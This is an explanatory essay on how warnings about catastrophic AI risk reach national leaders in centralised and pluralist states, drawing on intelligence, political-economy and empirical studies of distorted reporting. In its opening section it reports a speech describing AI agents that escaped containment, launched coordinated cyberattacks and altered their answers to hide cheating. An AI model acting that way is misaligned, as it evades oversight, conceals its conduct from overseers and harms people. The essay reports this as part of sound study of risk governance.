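# How warnings about catastrophic AI risk reach national leaders in centralised and pluralist states

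## What counts as a warning, and what it means for one to reach a leader

An engineer, a doctor or a physicist usually notices a technical danger before a national leader does, and the country's response depends on how that knowledge reaches its leaders. Intelligence officers, political scientists and disaster researchers have studied this process for decades, mostly in connection with wars, epidemics and accidents, and artificial intelligence now raises the same problem.

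A technical warning is a claim by people with specialist knowledge that a system or technology could cause grave harm, addressed to someone able to act. A strange gauge reading or a worried conversation between two colleagues is therefore not a warning. In *How to warn*, Meyer and Otto (2016) make the same distinction between signs or indications and actual warnings. Writing about war and mass atrocity, they criticise other researchers for blaming a lack of political will when governments fail to respond, while assuming those governments were properly warned.

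*The Warning Renaissance* (Proctor, 2024) reviewed the writing by and about American intelligence agencies and found surprisingly little agreement on what a warning is. Most of the writers do hold that a warning has to persuade. Proctor repeats a retort attributed to Henry Kissinger, the former US national security adviser: "You warned me, but you didn't convince me." According to a Defense Department handbook, a successful warning only has to make a decision possible, even if the decision is to do nothing. This less demanding standard suits technical dangers better, since experts can be wrong about a risk, or right about the risk and wrong about what it would take to avoid it. A leader who hears them out, weighs the matter and rejects their advice has still received the warning.

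Military analysts usually define a threat as a capability combined with an intent, but technical dangers often involve no intent. Proctor argues that the definition fits poorly when harm arises from a complex system without anyone planning it. No one intends a badly designed dam to fail, so a leader warned about one cannot check the warning against an enemy's motives. The leader has to judge the specialists instead, often without being able to follow their reasoning.

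### What experts warn of with advanced AI

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or worse, through misuse, accident or loss of control.

In misuse, a person uses an AI system to help do harm, for instance by having it explain how to make a pathogen or find a way into a power company's network. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), which governments initiated at a 2023 summit in Britain and more than 100 experts guided, records that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. In an accident, nobody intends harm, but the system invents a fact or writes faulty code, or an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) does damage before anyone can step in. In a loss of control, AI systems act against human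 wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) grades such events by severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun).

The evidence on loss of control changed quickly in 2026. The *International AI Safety Report*, which drew on research from before December 2025, judged that AI systems then lacked the capabilities for it. In September 2026, *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* described agents from leading companies that had escaped their containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide their cheating. An escape that people can still end is not yet full loss of control. The speech is still about as direct as a technical warning can be, because the Canadian computer scientist who chaired the report described the danger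 to governments himself.

Warnings about AI are hard to handle because most of them concern harm that has not happened. The *International AI Safety Report* uses the phrase "evidence dilemma" for the choice governments face between acting early, which may entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for conclusive data, which may leave people exposed. In July 2026, a UN scientific panel that Bengio co-chairs also warned that governments which hold out for clear evidence may lose their chance to act, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The Defense Department handbook that Proctor discusses similarly shows the time left for decisions shrinking as a threat becomes likelier and less ambiguous.

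### Five stages between the expert and the decision

People who say that a warning "reached" a leader can mean quite different things. Meyer (2020), in *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics*, observes that many experts, including the epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse, are content if officials have heard and understood them, and do not press anyone to accept, prioritise and act on their advice. Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019), in *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts*, ask when a warning gets foreign-policy makers to pay attention, change their attitudes and mobilise. These three stages all happen at the top. A warning that starts deep inside a laboratory or a ministry has to pass two earlier stages to get there, making five in total.

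Suppose a school's gym roof is rotting. The caretaker reports to a site manager, who reports to the head teacher, and only the head teacher can close the gym.

1. Someone detects the danger. The warning fails here if the caretaker sees a brown stain on the ceiling and takes it for an old leak.
2. The report goes up. The caretaker finds rot in a beam, but the site manager signed off the roof last spring and writes "some damp" in the monthly report.
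3. The leader hears it. The site manager reports the rot honestly, on page 30 of a maintenance file that the head teacher never opens.
4. The leader believes it. The head teacher reads page 30, remembers that the caretaker predicts a collapse every winter, and trusts last year's survey instead.
5. The leader acts. The head teacher believes every word, but exams start in the gym on Monday, and the repair waits until summer.

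Each failure leaves pupils sitting under a rotten beam, but each needs a different remedy. Training the caretaker to recognise rot does not stop a site manager from protecting their reputation.

Proctor describes a CIA study that uses the image of a "fragile chain of warning", in which a break at any link is enough for failure. If a warning had a four-in-five chance at each of the five stages, and success at one made no difference to the next, it would get through all five about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Nobody knows the real odds, but they may well be worse, because the upward stage repeats at every level of a hierarchy, and information can be filtered (dropped, softened or delayed) at each level.

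Leaders may disbelieve a warning because they hear so many. Meyer points out that warnings are rare in a scientist's working life, but senior officials get them constantly, usually with a request for money attached, and learn to ask what the warner stands to gain. They also judge a new danger by the last one they remember. Meyer suggests that European officials underestimated the coronavirus partly because they had planned for influenza and many remembered the accusation that Britain had overreacted to the mild swine flu of 2009. The warners who got through tended to have the decision-maker's personal trust already, along with a good track record and some willingness to take professional risks.

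Belief does not lead straight to action either. The National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018) describes how families facing a disaster lose time while parents fetch children from school or wait for everyone to gather. A head of government has to persuade a cabinet and find a budget. The management scholars Michael Watkins and Max Bazerman, as summarised by West in *Best In Brief*, divide a leader's part into recognition, prioritisation and mobilisation, and by recognition they mean little more than noticing. For national leaders the word needs a stricter sense. A leader has recognised a warning when they have heard it, believe it and treat it as a matter for decision. Recognition in this sense does not require action, because a leader can recognise a danger and decide, for good reasons or bad, to run the risk.

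### Centralised and pluralist states

Who stands between the expert and the leader depends on the kind of state. In a centralised state, one hierarchy controls appointments, the press and most official information. In a pluralist state, legislatures, courts, the press, companies and agencies can speak and act independently of the leader. The difference is clearest when a superior blocks a report, because the person who made it can still go to a newspaper in a pluralist state, while in a centralised state the same hierarchy controls the newspapers. Mukesh Kapila, then the UN's senior official in Sudan, did something similar in 2004, when he risked his career to warn about Darfur on BBC radio.

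Open channels also carry a lot of bad information, however, and a leader with a hundred sources of alarm may pay attention to none of them. This suggests the hypothesis that centralised states lose warnings mainly before they reach the leader, while pluralist states lose them mainly because the leader ignores or disbelieves them. The historical cases support it only in part.

"Centralised" and "pluralist" mark the ends of a scale. The *Democracy Report 2026* (2026), from the V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research group that rates political systems, counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies. The Pew Research Center, using the same data, divides these into 31 liberal democracies, 56 electoral democracies, 57 electoral autocracies and 35 closed autocracies. Countries also move along the scale. The United States has just lost its standing as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years,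 and V-Dem's measures of how far Congress and the courts constrain the president have fallen to their lowest levels in more than a century. A country's level of democracy is not quite the same as the number of routes open to a warning, but a legislature that no longer checks a president is a poorer route for news the president does not want.

Centralised states differ a good deal from one another. Under Stalin, an official who brought unwelcome news could be killed for it. Under Gorbachev, in the late 1980s, Soviet newspapers attacked ministries and a partly elected congress argued on live television. Before Xi Jinping became party leader in November 2012, China had a more collective leadership, a limit on presidential terms and some newspapers that investigated local officials. Xi has since taken more decisions himself and tightened control of the press, and the legislature abolished the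 term limit in 2018.

Experts in pluralist states also have bosses, because agencies, armies and companies are hierarchies. In 2020 the US Navy removed Captain Brett Crozier from command of the aircraft carrier Theodore Roosevelt after he copied too many people into an outspoken warning about the coronavirus on board, as Meyer recounts. Similarly, a warning from a researcher at a private AI company has to pass through managers and executives before it reaches a government, and the *International AI Safety Report* notes that developers have incentives to keep important information to themselves.

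### Why several leaders have to get there together

Restraint is a limit that rival states agree to place on building, testing or using a technology. A government can repair its own dams without other states' agreement, but it cannot remove a danger that a rival keeps building, and it may fear that stopping alone will give the rival the lead. Bengio told the Security Council that AI companies justify themselves by pointing to a race, and states can reason the same way.

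One well-informed leader is therefore not enough. The leaders of every state that could build the dangerous system have to act on the warning at about the same time, because recognition does not last. An election can replace a convinced leader with one who has yet to hear the warning, or a war can push the subject off the agenda. If two leaders each had an even chance of recognising a danger in a given year, independently of each other, both would do so in only one year out of four. With three leaders it would be one in eight. The odds are better in practice because a public accident can alarm two governments in the same week, and leaders can talk to each other. The *International AI Safety Report* and the UN panel are meant to give many governments the same findings at once. The outcome depends mostly on Washington and Beijing, and on how far the agreements they made in 2026 reflect recognition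 of the danger.

### Limits of the evidence

The best evidence of what a leader heard is in state papers, which are usually released decades later. Britain normally releases its files after 20 years. The United States declassifies most of its records after 25, with many exceptions, and historians gained proper access to Soviet files only after the state had collapsed. China's top-level party records for recent decades remain closed. For older cases, researchers can sometimes read both the memo and the leader's reply, but for AI they have to rely on official statements, press reports and leaks. The delay also biases comparisons between systems, because journalists and public inquiries can expose a blocked warning in a pluralist state within months, while a similar failure in a centralised state may never come to light.

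Researchers have also studied failures much more than successes. Proctor counts the shortage of detailed work on success as a major gap, which is unsurprising because prevented disasters rarely make news. Hindsight also distorts the record. King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019) recounts how Meyer came to doubt the familiar story, told about the Rwandan genocide and other cases, that leaders ignored plentiful and excellent warnings. After a disaster, people remember the one warning that proved right and forget the many mistaken ones that came with it. A fair test would count them all, which historians can rarely do.

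Most of this research covers how Western officials saw war and mass violence abroad. John Gentry and Joseph Gordon, two intelligence scholars whom Proctor cites, say strategic warning covers events six months to two years away. An AI warning may concern a model due for release next month or a system that nobody has built, so the lessons apply to AI by analogy and need checking against more closely related cases.

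Outsiders don't know what a sitting leader privately believes. A speech about the dangers of AI may express conviction or may be meant to suit a foreign audience, and a leader who says nothing may still be alarmed. When a leader does nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether the report never arrived, whether the leader read it and dismissed it, or whether the leader believed it and chose to carry on. Observers therefore rely on actions that go against a leader's other interests, such as an order that hurts a national champion or the creation of a regulator with real powers. These are the best signs available, but observers who rely on them will miss any leader who takes the danger seriously and sees nothing useful to do.

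## How a warning changes on its way up a hierarchy

State papers are released late and sitting leaders seldom reveal what they believe, so economists and political scientists also use models to study how bad news travels up a hierarchy. They assume that officials and rulers act in their own interests, and work out what then happens to the news. Their models leave out nearly everything about real governments. In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), one modeller called his own work a "toy model" that gives a rough idea of how things work but is often impractical for precise forecasts. That rough idea still suggests where in a hierarchy to look for a report that went missing.

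### Loss at every level

Gordon Tullock, an economist and former American diplomat, published *The Politics of Bureaucracy* in 1965. According to Coyne's *The Politics of Bureaucracy and the Failure of Post-War Reconstruction*, Tullock's argument starts from the absence of a profit figure to judge people by in a government office. Without one, the surest way to get promoted is to please the boss. Most officials are also bosses, and depend on subordinates who are trying to please them.

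Tullock compared reporting to the children's game of "whispering down the lane", in which a message gets garbled as people repeat it. The distortion grows with the number of people in the chain and the complexity of the message, even if nobody lies. Technical warnings are especially vulnerable because they usually come with conditions. For example, an engineer might write that a dam is safe unless the reservoir passes a certain mark after a wet spring, and a hurried official two levels up might repeat only that the dam is safe.

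Officials at the top also can't absorb everything their subordinates know. Tullock thought that would take a talent "hundreds of times as great" as that of the lower ranks. If a manager receives ten pages from each of five subordinates and sends ten pages upward, four-fifths of the material is lost. If every level does the same, a leader five levels up reads one page in 3,125. Managers must choose what to pass on, and Mises Wire, the website of a free-market institute, draws on Tullock to object that assuming managers choose the best information ignores whether they have any incentive to do so.

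All of this can happen outside a dictatorship. Coyne's example is the American occupation of Iraq, where officials dismissed thousands of members of the old ruling party without consulting people on the ground. Stockfisch also argued, in a RAND report on American defence management, that the quality of information would not improve until the department addressed the incentives of the people producing it.

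Other theorists see some benefit in extra levels. According to Econlib, a larger bureaucracy gathers more information but transmits it less reliably, which implies that some intermediate size is best. Reitzig and Maciejovsky note that theories conflict on how hierarchy affects managers' willingness to act on information. In one economic theory, middle managers should use their superiors as a second check to avoid wrongly rejecting something good, so they would pass a doubtful report up and let the boss decide. Whether an official passes on a warning therefore depends largely on whether they expect more trouble for missing a danger or for raising a false alarm.

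Tullock's main remedy was to let lower officials decide more for themselves, so that a warning passes through fewer people. That works for repairing a rotten gym roof, but not for an agreement with a rival state, which no site manager can sign. He also recommended random checks on subordinates' work, which a leader can use even when the decision has to stay at the top.

### Advisers who want something else

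Tullock's officials garble messages and please their bosses. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied a narrower problem. An adviser knows exactly how things stand and advises a listener who doesn't, and who has to decide what to do. The listener can't check the advice, and the adviser faces no direct penalty for misleading. The two want somewhat different decisions, and both know by how much. Crawford and Sobel proved that under these conditions the adviser can convey only a rough version of the truth, which generally gets rougher as their interests diverge.

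Suppose danger is measured from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and the leader wants a response that matches the danger. The adviser wants a response 10 points weaker, because his department will have to pay for it. If the leader believed his figures, he would report a danger of 60 as 50. The leader would expect this and add 10, the adviser would lower his figure further, and exact figures would soon stop being informative. The most informative stable arrangement has just two messages, "below 70" and "above 70". The leader responds to them at 35 and 85, the middle of each band. An adviser who knows that the danger is exactly 70 would like a response of 60, which is equally far from both, so he has no reason to misreport.

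A danger of 65 therefore gets a response of 35, even though the leader knows how the adviser thinks. The adviser can credibly send three different messages when the gap is 5 points, but can convey nothing once it reaches 25.

The same arithmetic applies in reverse to a campaigning scientist who wants 10 points more action than the leader does. She raises the alarm whenever the true figure is above 30, so the leader responds at 65 even when it is 95. This gives senior officials a reason to ask what a warner stands to gain, a habit Meyer noticed. The leader learns a good deal, however, when an official known for playing things down says "above 70".

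The model assumes one adviser, one conversation and no evidence. Those assumptions don't hold for a scientist who can give the leader test results that the leader's own staff can reproduce, or for one who would lose a long-standing reputation by exaggerating.

### The dictator's dilemma, and when it exists

Advisers to a dictator have more to fear than a cut to their department's budget. In 1998 the economist Ronald Wintrobe gave the name "dictator's dilemma" to the idea that repression deprives a ruler of honest information, including about threats to his own rule. He reasoned that people who fear a ruler hide what they think, so the ruler knows less about them and has more cause to feel insecure. Wintrobe concluded that the more power a dictator has, "the more reason he or she has to be afraid".

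Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?*, accept the first half of this and dispute the second. In their model, neither the ruler nor the opposition knows whether the public likes the ruler, but both see a public signal, such as the mood of a rally. A popular ruler always gets cheers. An unpopular one sometimes gets them too, more often in more repressive regimes. The ruler then decides whether to call out the security forces, which costs less in a more repressive state because they are already on the payroll. The opposition decides whether to challenge him, and wins only if he is unpopular and has not called out the forces.

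If the crowd jeers, everyone knows the ruler is unpopular, and he calls out the forces. Cheers are harder to interpret. In an illustrative case, the ruler has a 40% chance of being popular, and the opposition will act if it is more than 30% sure that he isn't.

- In a mild regime, an unpopular ruler gets cheers 20% of the time. Cheers then mean a 77% chance that he is popular, the opposition stays at home, and he survives without doing anything.
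- In a moderately repressive regime, where an unpopular ruler gets cheers half the time, the figure is 57%. The opposition now challenges him. If calling out the forces would cost him half the value of staying in power, he does better to gamble on being popular, and he sometimes loses. Romania's Nicolae Ceaușescu, whom a crowd in Bucharest jeered four days before his death in December 1989, is their example of a ruler misled in this way.
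- In a very repressive regime, he gets cheers 90% of the time even when people dislike him, and they mean almost nothing (43%). If the forces now cost him only a fifth of the value of power, he calls them out whether or not he needs to.

The dilemma therefore exists only when the public signal is favourable and the regime is repressive enough for the opposition to doubt it. The middle case, in which the ruler gambles, also requires that he was initially rather unlikely to be popular. Repression still destroys information, as Wintrobe held, but it doesn't always make a ruler less secure. His prospects drop sharply once repression passes the point where the opposition stops believing public displays of support, and they recover as force becomes easier to use. Elections that the ruler partly controls also ease the dilemma, because a win persuades the opposition more than a rally does. Gehlbach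 and colleagues add that this can allow more repression.

A ruler who can't tell whether people hate him can station police on every corner, but police are no substitute for knowing about technical dangers such as a cracked reactor or an AI system that its developers can't control. Information about these dangers can be lost too, but this model only assumes that people hide their views of the ruler. Whether they also keep quiet about a faulty machine probably depends on who vouched for it. If a minister promised that it was safe, reporting the fault means contradicting the minister.

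### Loyal advisers and able ones

A ruler whose subjects are too frightened to tell him the truth might look for better informants. Egorov and Sonin (2024), in *Authoritarian Institutions*, a survey of research on dictatorships, describe the drawbacks. A free press would tell him the truth, but it would tell his citizens too. A secret service reports to him alone, but relying on it means sharing power with it. In earlier work with Sergei Guriev, they found that dictators with plenty of oil allowed less press freedom. Poorer ones need the press to stay informed and to keep their bureaucrats doing their jobs well.

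Egorov and Sonin's 2011 paper, *Dictators and Their Viziers*, is about the vizier, the person a ruler appoints to keep him informed. A capable vizier is better at spotting real threats, and so at knowing when to change sides. In the model, a vizier betrays the ruler by suppressing a warning. He sees that the ruler is in danger but tells him that all is well, then collects a reward from whoever takes over.

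*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) gives a newer version that allows a quick calculation. Suppose a ruler is vulnerable one time in four. An adviser who stays honest earns one year's salary, and one who lies loses the equivalent of nine years' salary if the ruler survives. An adviser who judges the danger correctly 90% of the time can be 75% sure that a threat he sees is real, and he will be tempted to lie if the opposition offers him more than about 4.3 years' salary, to be paid if the ruler falls. An adviser who is right only 60% of the time can be just 33% sure, and the opposition would have to offer him more than 21 years' salary. A ruler who can't see what the opposition is offering therefore has good reason to hire the second adviser, despite the worse information.

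How far a ruler favours loyalty over ability in his advisers depends on what he would lose if overthrown. One who expects a safe retirement can risk having clever people around him, but one who expects to be executed cannot. In the 2026 manuscript, a ruler who kills his rivals faces fewer challengers for a while, but gives whoever eventually beats him a reason to kill him too. With more at stake, he appoints loyal but less able advisers and makes worse decisions. Egorov and Sonin call the result a "degenerate autocracy". In their model, a path on which every winner represses the loser is always possible. A less repressive path exists only under some conditions, and where both exist, advisers on the less repressive one are at least as able. A new ruler may well start out with brilliant advisers and lose them as he comes to fear for his position.

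Mediocre advisers also give bad advice on matters unrelated to coups, so the theory applies to technical warnings too. A minister chosen for loyalty has no motive to hide a reactor flaw from the ruler, but he may not understand why the engineers are worried.

The evidence from China is mixed. According to Egorov and Sonin's survey, one study found that the Cultural Revolution purged the most competent members of the elite and replaced them with mediocre people. Another found that the party after Mao avoided this by rotating officials through jobs and promoting from within, while a third found that nepotism mattered a great deal at the very top. A study of 12,000 appointments in the Chinese army found that loyalists gained ground on officers with combat experience when the leadership's worries shifted from foreign to domestic threats. Egorov and Sonin grant that, for the disastrous wars in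 their 2026 manuscript, one can find arguments that justified each decision at the time.

In one model, a ruler appoints two advisers who judge separately. This gives him more information and makes each adviser warier of lying, because the other may tell the truth, so he can risk appointing abler people. He still chooses less able advisers when he has more to lose.

### More channels, more noise

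A pluralist state has many more than two sources, and the leader doesn't appoint most of them. Economists contrast a hierarchy with what they call a polyarchy. In *Communication In Organizations*, individuals in a polyarchy each accept or reject a project on their own judgement, while in a hierarchy a higher level judges each accepted project again. Everyone sometimes makes mistakes, so the repeated checks in a hierarchy stop more bad projects but also more good ones. If the same applies to warnings, the leader of a hierarchy hears fewer false alarms than the leader of a polyarchy but also misses more true warnings.

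In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), Roberta Wohlstetter used two terms from communications engineering, signals for the evidence that points to what is coming and noise for the irrelevant or misleading evidence around it. Before the Japanese attack in December 1941, American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages, and Washington sent its Pacific commanders an explicit war warning. But much of the evidence pointed to the Philippines or Southeast Asia, and earlier alerts in Hawaii had come to nothing. Wohlstetter argued that the Americans had plenty of signals but no way to pick them out at the time, although they are easy to see in hindsight.

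In a 1978 article on why intelligence failures are inevitable, the political scientist Richard Betts argued that in the best-known cases, decision-makers most often made the crucial mistakes, and the people who collected the information did so much less often. Reforms don't fix this because each has its own drawback. If analysts sound the alarm sooner, they raise more false alarms and people stop responding. If several agencies compete, the leader can pick the assessment that suits him. If an official is assigned to argue the opposite case, people soon treat his objections as routine and discount them.

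### A worked example

Some invented numbers illustrate how large these effects could be. A warning has to pass five levels to reach the leader. Each level passes on a true warning with probability 0.8 and a false alarm with probability 0.4, because officials have some ability to tell them apart. The centralised state has one chain of levels. The pluralist state has ten, running through institutions such as ministries, newspapers and a legislature, and the leader hears an alarm if at least one chain delivers it.

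A single chain delivers a true warning 33% of the time (the same calculation as for the five stages between expert and decision) and a false alarm 1% of the time (0.4⁵). With ten independent chains, at least one delivers the true warning 98% of the time and a given false alarm 10% of the time. If one true warning and fifty false alarms are in circulation, a leader with one chain hears fewer than one alarm on average, and 39% of the alarms that get through are true. A leader with ten chains hears about six, and 17% are true.

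If each leader has learned from experience to believe alarms about as often as they turn out to be right, the true warning is both heard and believed 13% of the time in the centralised state and 16% in the pluralist one. The pluralist leader is much more likely to hear the warning, but only slightly more likely to both hear and believe it.

The pluralist leader can do much better by counting the chains that carry the same alarm. A true warning arrives through more than three of the ten chains on average, while a false alarm that gets through usually arrives through only one. If the leader takes up only alarms that arrive through at least two chains, a true warning still gets through 89% of the time, and 80% of the alarms that pass are true.

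This holds only if the chains are independent. If ten newspapers and ministries all rely on one official's report, the chance that a true warning gets through is again 33%, but the leader believes that ten sources agree. It may be more typical for the ten chains to share only their two lowest levels, say a laboratory manager and a company executive. Only 64% of true warnings (0.8²) then get past the executive, and adding journalists further up cannot raise that share.

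| Route to the leader | True warning gets through | False alarms that get through, out of 50 | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain | 33% | 0.5 | 39% |
| Ten independent chains | 98% | 4.9 | 17% |
| Ten independent chains, counting only alarms that arrive by two or more | 89% | 0.2 | 80% |
| Ten chains sharing the two lowest levels | 64% | 3.9 | 14% |
| Ten chains sharing the two lowest levels, counting only alarms that arrive by two or more | 63% | 1.0 | 38% |

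When two reporting chains share their lowest levels, the leader loses a third of the true warnings but receives only a fifth fewer false alarms. Waiting for a second source also becomes a less reliable check, because both chains can repeat a shared manager's mistake.

### Where each kind of state should fail

The models support the hypothesis that centralised states fail mainly at passing reports up. Officials there have more to fear, and the ruler may have chosen them for loyalty. Fear also has a large effect when reports pass through a single chain. If it lowers the chance that each of five levels passes on a true warning from 80% to 60%, the chance that the warning reaches the leader falls from 33% to 8%. When the archives of a centralised state open, they should show that an official below the leader, with a reason to play the warning down, stopped or softened it.

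When pluralist states fail to act on a warning, the main reason will probably be that leaders did not believe it. The states' records are likely to show that the warning arrived, perhaps several times, among others that sounded just as urgent and turned out to be wrong.

Centralised and pluralist states can each have the problems typical of the other. A centralised ruler who has a few rival services report separately will hear more, but will have to choose between their accounts. In a pluralist state, the leader may never hear of a danger that only one company or agency knows about.

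## How much officials distort what they report upward

Theories of hierarchy predict that officials will play down bad news, but not by how much. To measure that, a researcher needs to know both what an official reported and what was true, and the official often controls both kinds of information. The best studies compare the report with a second measure of the same thing that the official couldn't alter.

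### Air pollution in Chinese cities

Chinese cities used to measure their own air pollution. The central government set pollution targets and rewarded cities for meeting them, as the economist Guojun He explains in VoxDev's *Technology as a tool for governance* (2020). From about 2008 to 2012, cities reported their number of "Blue Sky Days", when a pollution index stayed within a cut-off. An earlier study found that readings bunched suspiciously at that cut-off, according to *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026), a set of slides on newer research. The government then built about 1,500 automated monitoring stations across 367 cities.

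Air pollution monitoring became automatic on different days in different cities. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) compared the readings just before and just after each switch. A new monitor doesn't make the air dirtier, so a sudden jump should come from a change in reporting. Across 654 comparisons, reported levels of PM10 (particles small enough to breathe in) rose by 35% immediately and stayed up. If the automated readings are right, the cities had been leaving out about a quarter of their PM10 (1 − 1/1.35 ≈ 26%).

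Greenstone and colleagues found in the working-paper version that poorer cities and cities with dirtier air under-reported pollution more. The central government therefore had the least accurate information about some of the places where people were in most danger. Residents probably believed the earlier figures too, because online searches for face masks and air filters increased after monitoring was automated.

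Old equipment that missed some of the dust would also produce a jump, and poorer cities may have had worse equipment, so the jump doesn't prove that every city was lying.

*Strategic Capture of Monitors* describes how under-reporting returned even after automation, once local officials formed new collusive ties with the monitors, so a measure is independent only while officials have no hold over the people who run it.

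### Economic growth seen from space

*How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) estimates that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%, so an economy that grew by 3% would be reported as growing by about 4%. The paper compares official growth figures with satellite images of light at night, which generally increases as places get richer and which governments have little scope to fake. The same increase in light went with more reported growth in authoritarian countries than in democracies.

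In a 2018 version of the paper, Martinez checked whether light and output were related differently in autocracies because of economic structure (such as more heavy industry), urbanisation, electrification or the quality of statistical offices. None of these explained the gap. The timing is stronger evidence of exaggeration. The gap widened in years of low growth, before elections, and after a country stopped qualifying for foreign aid. Governments have more reason to exaggerate at these times, and it is hard to see why the link between light and output would change at the same times for another reason. The 35% is an average, so it can't show how far any particular government exaggerates.

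It is also unclear whether inflated growth figures come from rulers deceiving the public or officials deceiving rulers. Governments publish these figures for voters, investors and donors, so a ruler can order a flattering number while privately knowing the real one. Martinez's figure mixes the two kinds of deception, so it doesn't measure how badly informed autocrats are. The Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the paper includes evidence for both. Li Keqiang, who became China's premier, allegedly admitted that the country's official GDP estimates were unreliable, which suggests that the leadership was not entirely fooled. The Soviet state executed the civil servants in charge of the 1937 census because it disliked their findings, which gave their successors reason to report a larger population.

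### What a local office leaves out

Omission is more dangerous to a leader than steady exaggeration. A leader who knows that growth figures run about a third too high can adjust them, but cannot correct for a report that never arrived. Omission is also harder to study, because researchers rarely see what an office decided not to send.

In December 2014, emails leaked online from the Communist Party's propaganda department in a prefecture (the level of government between a province and a county) in south-central China. One of the department's jobs was to collect citizens' online complaints and report them to the province. The emails included both the reports sent to the province and those that staff kept for local use, so Pan and Chen (2018), in *Concealing Corruption*, could compare what the department knew with what it told its superiors.

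Between January and November 2014 the department logged 1,412 different complaints and passed on 590 of them, or 42%.

| What the complaint was about | Logged | Sent to the province |
|---|---|---|
| All complaints | 1,412 | 590 (42%) |
| Wrongdoing by the prefecture's own government | 78 | 17 (22%) |
| Wrongdoing in counties where prefecture leaders had been born or had worked | 187 | 71 (38%) |
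| Wrongdoing in other counties | 136 | 68 (50%) |

After Pan and Chen accounted for other explanations, including how many people the problem affected and whether the province was responsible for fixing it, a complaint against the prefecture was still about 21 percentage points less likely to be reported upward. The difference between connected and unconnected counties was about 11 points, and the statistical evidence for it was weaker.

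Staff did report some bad news. Complaints about student safety and welfare were more likely than most to reach the province, as were some accusations of violence and illegal land deals in a county. The department was mainly protecting particular people. This fits the suspicion that whether an official reports a faulty AI system depends on who vouched for it.

Officials were 46 percentage points less likely to pass on complaints affecting many people than complaints affecting one person or household. This may be a fluke, since only about 5% of the complaints were individual ones. But if the pattern is real, a system that works this way would be very bad at handling catastrophic risks, which affect many people at once.

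The head of the propaganda department owed his promotion to the prefecture's leaders, whom he was supposed to monitor. He also ran little risk of punishment. Pan and Chen argue that a department that reports regularly but leaves things out has technically followed its instructions, so party inspectors are less likely to punish it than an office that invents figures. By December 2016, Xi Jinping's anti-corruption campaign had not implicated any of the prefecture-level officials, including those whom citizens had accused.

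This evidence comes from one prefecture in one year, and nobody checked whether the complaints were true. Pan and Chen couldn't confirm that the archive was genuine, although its size and complexity make a forgery unlikely. The province may also have learned things by phone or in meetings. Most of the complaints were still on national websites that the prefecture couldn't censor, so provincial officials with enough staff could have found them. However, the prefecture doesn't seem to have been unusual, since 45 of 54 randomly sampled prefectures had leaders with the same mix of career incentives.

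### When a true report would not have been enough

Between 16.5 and 45 million people died in China's famine of 1959 to 1961. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, put much of the blame on the rules for collecting grain. A common account, which the central government also gave, is that local officials exaggerated their harvests and the state then took too much grain.

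Researchers studying China's Great Famine couldn't trust the harvest figures of the time, so they estimated production from weather, soil, land area and rural population. They also checked the death figures against the 1990 census, which county officials in 1959 could not have tampered with. They counted how many people born in each year were still alive, since a severe famine leaves fewer survivors among those born just before or during it.

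"The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959–1961" estimates that the countryside had about 2,329 calories per person per day after the state took its share of the 1959 harvest, while people needed about 804 to stay alive. There was enough food on average, and people starved because it was in the wrong places. Death rates were higher in the regions that grew more food per person.

This happened because the government fixed each region's quota in advance, based on past harvests, and took a larger share from productive regions. Suppose it plans to leave everyone 150 kilograms of grain. It expects a rich region to grow 400 kilograms per person, so it sets the quota at 250. It expects a poor region to grow 200, so it sets the quota at 50. If harvests then fall by a fifth everywhere, the rich region grows 320 and keeps 70, while the poor region grows 160 and keeps 110. People in the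 rich region starve, although they grew twice as much.

In what they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation covering 19 provinces, Meng and colleagues estimate that this mechanism explains 32% to 43% of the deaths. The officials who lied may still be partly to blame, because exaggerated figures from one year could have raised the quota for the next. Another study that Meng and colleagues cite attributes about 16% of the deaths to political radicalism, which pushed procurement up.

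The case illustrates that accurate warnings help only if someone can change course when they arrive. The state collected grain around November, deaths peaked early in 1960, and the government did not respond systematically until that summer. Even after an honest report of a bad harvest, officials would have had no easy way to lower the quota.

### Federal scientists in the United States

The evidence from the United States, by contrast, comes mostly from surveys that ask government scientists whether anyone has interfered with their work. This is easier than measuring how the interference changed the reports.

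The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that campaigns against political interference in science, has surveyed government scientists about such interference since 2004. For *Getting Science Back on Track* (2023), it wrote to 46,616 scientists at six agencies in the autumn of 2022, and 1,828 (3.92%) replied. Of those, 26% reported being asked to leave politically contentious words out of their scientific work, 16% reported being told to avoid certain topics, and 23% reported censoring themselves.

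These percentages are nearly impossible to generalise. The 26% is 456 people. The true share would be 1% if none of the scientists who did not reply had had the same experience, and 97% if all of them had. Neither extreme is plausible, but people with a grievance may be more likely to reply, and frightened people less likely.

Comparisons over time are slightly more useful, if similar people answered each time. *Perceived losses of scientific integrity under the Trump administration* (Goldman, Carter and colleagues, 2020) reports that the previous survey, in 2018, went to more than 63,000 scientists at 16 agencies. Scientists were much happier in 2022, under President Biden, than in 2018, under President Trump, on most questions but not on the one about contentious words. The share who said yes to that question rose from 30% to 36% at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and from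 14% to 25% at the Food and Drug Administration, but fell at the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Agriculture. This suggests that some pressure to soften language comes from the agencies themselves, whoever is president.

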